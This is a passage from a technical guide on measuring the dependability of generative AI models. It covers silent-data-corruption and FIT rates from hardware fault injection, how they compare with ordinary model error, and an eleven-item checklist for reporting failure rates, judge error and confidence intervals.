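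The SDC rate in the airline's 1,000 fault-injection runs depends on which replies the analyst counts. It is 15% for changed replies, 8.5% for wrong replies and 3% for replies that the fault made wrong. For 10 megabits of memory, these rates correspond to 30.7, 17.4 and 6.1 FIT.

The failure rate also depends on the network. In one buffer of the chip that Li and colleagues studied, faults caused an SDC 69.7% of the time with ConvNet and 0.16% of the time with AlexNet, which gives 87.5 and 0.2 FIT. For some other buffers, they list an SDC probability of 0.00% after 3,000 injected faults. By the rule of three, the true probability could be as high as 0.1%, or 0.02 FIT per megabit.

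A FIT rate covers only failures caused by hardware faults, which are a tiny part of all failures in generated text. If a chip produces 1,000 replies an hour, 10.2 FIT means about one corrupted reply in 100 billion, while the airline's model gets nearly one in ten wrong without any hardware fault. Adding the two rates would hide the hardware figure, so the analyst should report them separately.

### A reporting checklist

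Fiedler's checklist for model judges asks for the estimation method, the labelled data, the judge's error rates and the meaning of the confidence interval. A dependability report on a generative model needs those and several other items:

1. The system tested, with the model version, instructions and sampling settings, and whether the count is of runs, requests or whole conversations.
2. The failure criterion, the date on which the analyst fixed it, and the number of failures at each level of severity.
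3. Where the test requests came from, and any known differences from real use.
4. The oracle for each property, including the version and prompt of any model judge.
5. The numbers of correct, wrong, reading-dependent and undecided outputs, with unparseable outputs and refusals listed separately, before any percentage.
6. The failure rate with undecided outputs counted as correct and as failures. A safety claim uses the second figure.
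7. The judge's raw figure, the corrected figure and the method of correction, with the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate and the number of human labels behind each.
8. A confidence interval, and whether it covers the sample of requests, the human labels, repeated runs or all of these. If no test failed, the report gives the upper bound and not "0%".
9. The number of runs per request and the rule for combining them.
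10. For a comparison of two systems, the judge's error rates on each of them.
11. For injected faults, the numbers of runs, crashes and SDCs, the rule that defines an SDC, and the raw fault rate and memory size behind any FIT figure.
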